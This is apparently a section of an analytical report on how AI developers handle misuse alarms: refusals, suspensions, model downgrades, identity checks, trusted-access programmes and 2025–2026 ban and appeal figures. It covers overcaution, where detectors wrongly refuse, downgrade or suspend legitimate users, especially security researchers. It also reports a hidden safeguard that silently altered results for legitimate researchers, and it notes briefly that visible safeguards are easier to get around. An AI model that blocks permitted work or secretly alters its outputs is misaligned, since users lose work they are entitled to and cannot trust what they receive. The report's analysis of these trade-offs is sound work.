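Suppose a refused reply costs an innocent user two minutes, and a suspension costs three working days, or 24 hours. These figures are invented, like the rates below. One service refuses a reply whenever its detector raises an alarm, which happens in 1% of innocent conversations. Another suspends the account, but uses a much stricter threshold that only one innocent conversation in 10,000 crosses. For every million innocent conversations, the costs are:

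- Refusals: 10,000 × 2 minutes = 333 hours
- Suspensions: 100 × 24 hours = 2,400 hours

The second service makes 1% as many mistakes as the first, but those mistakes do seven times as much total harm to innocent users. To keep the harm to the first service's level, it could wrongly suspend at most 14 users per million conversations.

This sum ignores the harm that each response prevents. An attacker can try again after a refusal, but a suspension at least forces them to find another account. Suspension may therefore be worth the greater harm it does to users flagged by mistake, but only where the evidence is strong.

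Having a person check each alarm before the service acts would prevent many wrongful suspensions. But at five minutes each, the 10,000 alarms in this section's first example would take 833 hours to review, or about 98 hours for each harmful conversation found. With the second automatic stage, reviewers would need only about nine hours to read the remaining 107 alarms. That makes human review practical for the few cases that might end in a suspension, though it still exposes innocent people's conversations to a stranger.

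### Milder responses

Developers have several options between doing nothing and closing an account. Anthropic's usage policy, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* (2026), lets the company slow, suspend or end a user's access and block or modify replies.

OpenAI often gives the user a weaker model instead of a refusal. Its *Cyber Safety* explains that when OpenAI's systems flag a request to Codex as suspicious, another model answers it. The company admits that this can happen to legitimate requests, some of which have nothing to do with security, and asks users to report mistakes. A false alarm may barely affect someone fixing a web page, but a security researcher loses the abilities they needed.

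Repeated alarms lead to stronger measures. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI can redirect all of an account's requests until the user joins its trusted-access programme or the restriction ends. Waiting for several alarms before restricting an account seems reasonable if false alarms fall on users at random, since a single alarm may then be bad luck.

Waiting for repeated alarms before restricting an account protects users in general but concentrates the remaining mistakes on specialists. Suppose a system wrongly flags 5% of a security researcher's requests and 0.01% of everyone else's, and each person sends 100 requests a day. The researcher sets off five false alarms on an average day, while another user sets off one every hundred days. A rule that restricts accounts after three alarms in a day would almost never affect the ordinary user, but it would restrict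 the researcher on almost nine days out of ten, even if the alarms were independent.

A user who sees a notice can at least complain about a false alarm or work around it. According to LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash*, a hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5 altered results for some people doing legitimate machine-learning research, who had no way of knowing. Anthropic explained that it could aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly and so raise very few false alarms. A visible one is easier to get around, so it has to cover more requests. The company nevertheless called hiding the safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and made it visible.

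That decision makes sense in terms of expected harm. The hidden safeguard produced fewer false alarms, but each could do more harm, because a researcher might rely on the altered results for weeks. Users also can't appeal or report a decision they don't know about, so the developer learns less about its mistakes.

### Identity checks and trusted access

Another way to reduce false alarms is to find out who the user is. An identity check is much milder than a suspension for users who can pass it. Suppose the stricter service above asks its 100 wrongly flagged users for identification, which takes each of them fifteen minutes. Together they lose 25 hours instead of 2,400. But if five of them can't pass the check and lose access for three days, that adds 120 hours, so most of the lost time falls on the people the check wrongly rejects.

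Such rejections may already be happening. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reported that several Russian passport holders, including a paying subscriber living in New Zealand, had lost their Claude accounts after identity checks. Anthropic does not offer Claude in every country, but it has not confirmed that nationality was the reason.

Trusted-access programmes relax some restrictions for people who have shown that they need to do sensitive work. They are aimed at the specialists whom ordinary thresholds wrongly flag most often, so each one admitted removes a steady source of false alarms. Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program, and its *Safeguards* help pages list separate security requirements for members. OpenAI runs Trusted Access for Cyber, in which individuals can verify their identity online and companies can request access for a whole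 team. OpenAI says it wants very few users to need the programme, which would require its ordinary checks to become accurate enough for most security work.

OpenAI says that applicants to Daybreak, which gives access to its more capable security tools, must describe their organisation, its security abilities and the defensive work they want to do. Approval isn't automatic, and individuals must be at least 18. The lower tier, Daybreak Blue, covers only the approved person or service, using a particular model in a particular workspace or project. The higher tier, Daybreak Red, needs a separate application. These limits reduce the damage a thief could do with a trusted account, but they may also subject a researcher who starts a new project to the ordinary checks again.

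The programmes can also reject the people they are meant for. In a post on OpenAI's forum titled *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company describes being refused access despite passing the identity check. Anthropic's programme had accepted the same person immediately. OpenAI's support staff said they had no way to pass the case on. One complaint doesn't show how common such refusals are, but it illustrates why these programmes need their own appeals process.

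All of these schemes are for cybersecurity work. A novelist or a curious student has no employer to vouch for them and no comparable scheme to apply to, so they depend on the ordinary filters being accurate.

### Suspended accounts and appeals

Anthropic (2026) reported that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. For the same months of 2025, Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 bans, 35,000 appeals and 1,000 reversals. The share of appeals that succeeded therefore rose from about 3% to 11%.

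These numbers aren't enough to calculate a false-positive rate, which is the share of innocent users whom Anthropic bans, because the company doesn't report how many innocent users it has. The reversals give a rough minimum of 0.37% for the share of bans in 2026 that were mistaken. The true share is probably higher, because some innocent people will have opened a new account or gone to a competitor instead of appealing. If 11% of all the bans had been mistaken, about 1.2 million would have been wrongful, but that is probably too high, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal.

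The figures also cover much more than semantic limits, because Anthropic doesn't separate bans for misuse from bans for breaking its terms of service or using Claude from unsupported countries. The higher success rate might mean its systems made more mistakes in 2026, or that its reviewers became more willing to correct them.

In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires Anthropic to publish reports on its moderation of some Claude.ai features, including how it handles complaints. Appeals are most useful to people who have lost an account, because a user who was refused a single reply would usually have reworded the question or given up before anyone could review the refusal.

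The harm of a suspension also depends on how much it covers. In November 2026, a developer lost his entire Google account while trying to use Antigravity. Losing a Google account can lock someone out of their email, photos and files, and every outside service they sign into with it. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Google called the suspension a mistake by its anti-hijacking systems and said it had nothing to do with AI use. Google also said that misusing Gemini or Antigravity disables only that service, and only after a warning. It is expanding verification by text message so that more people can recover a suspended account themselves.
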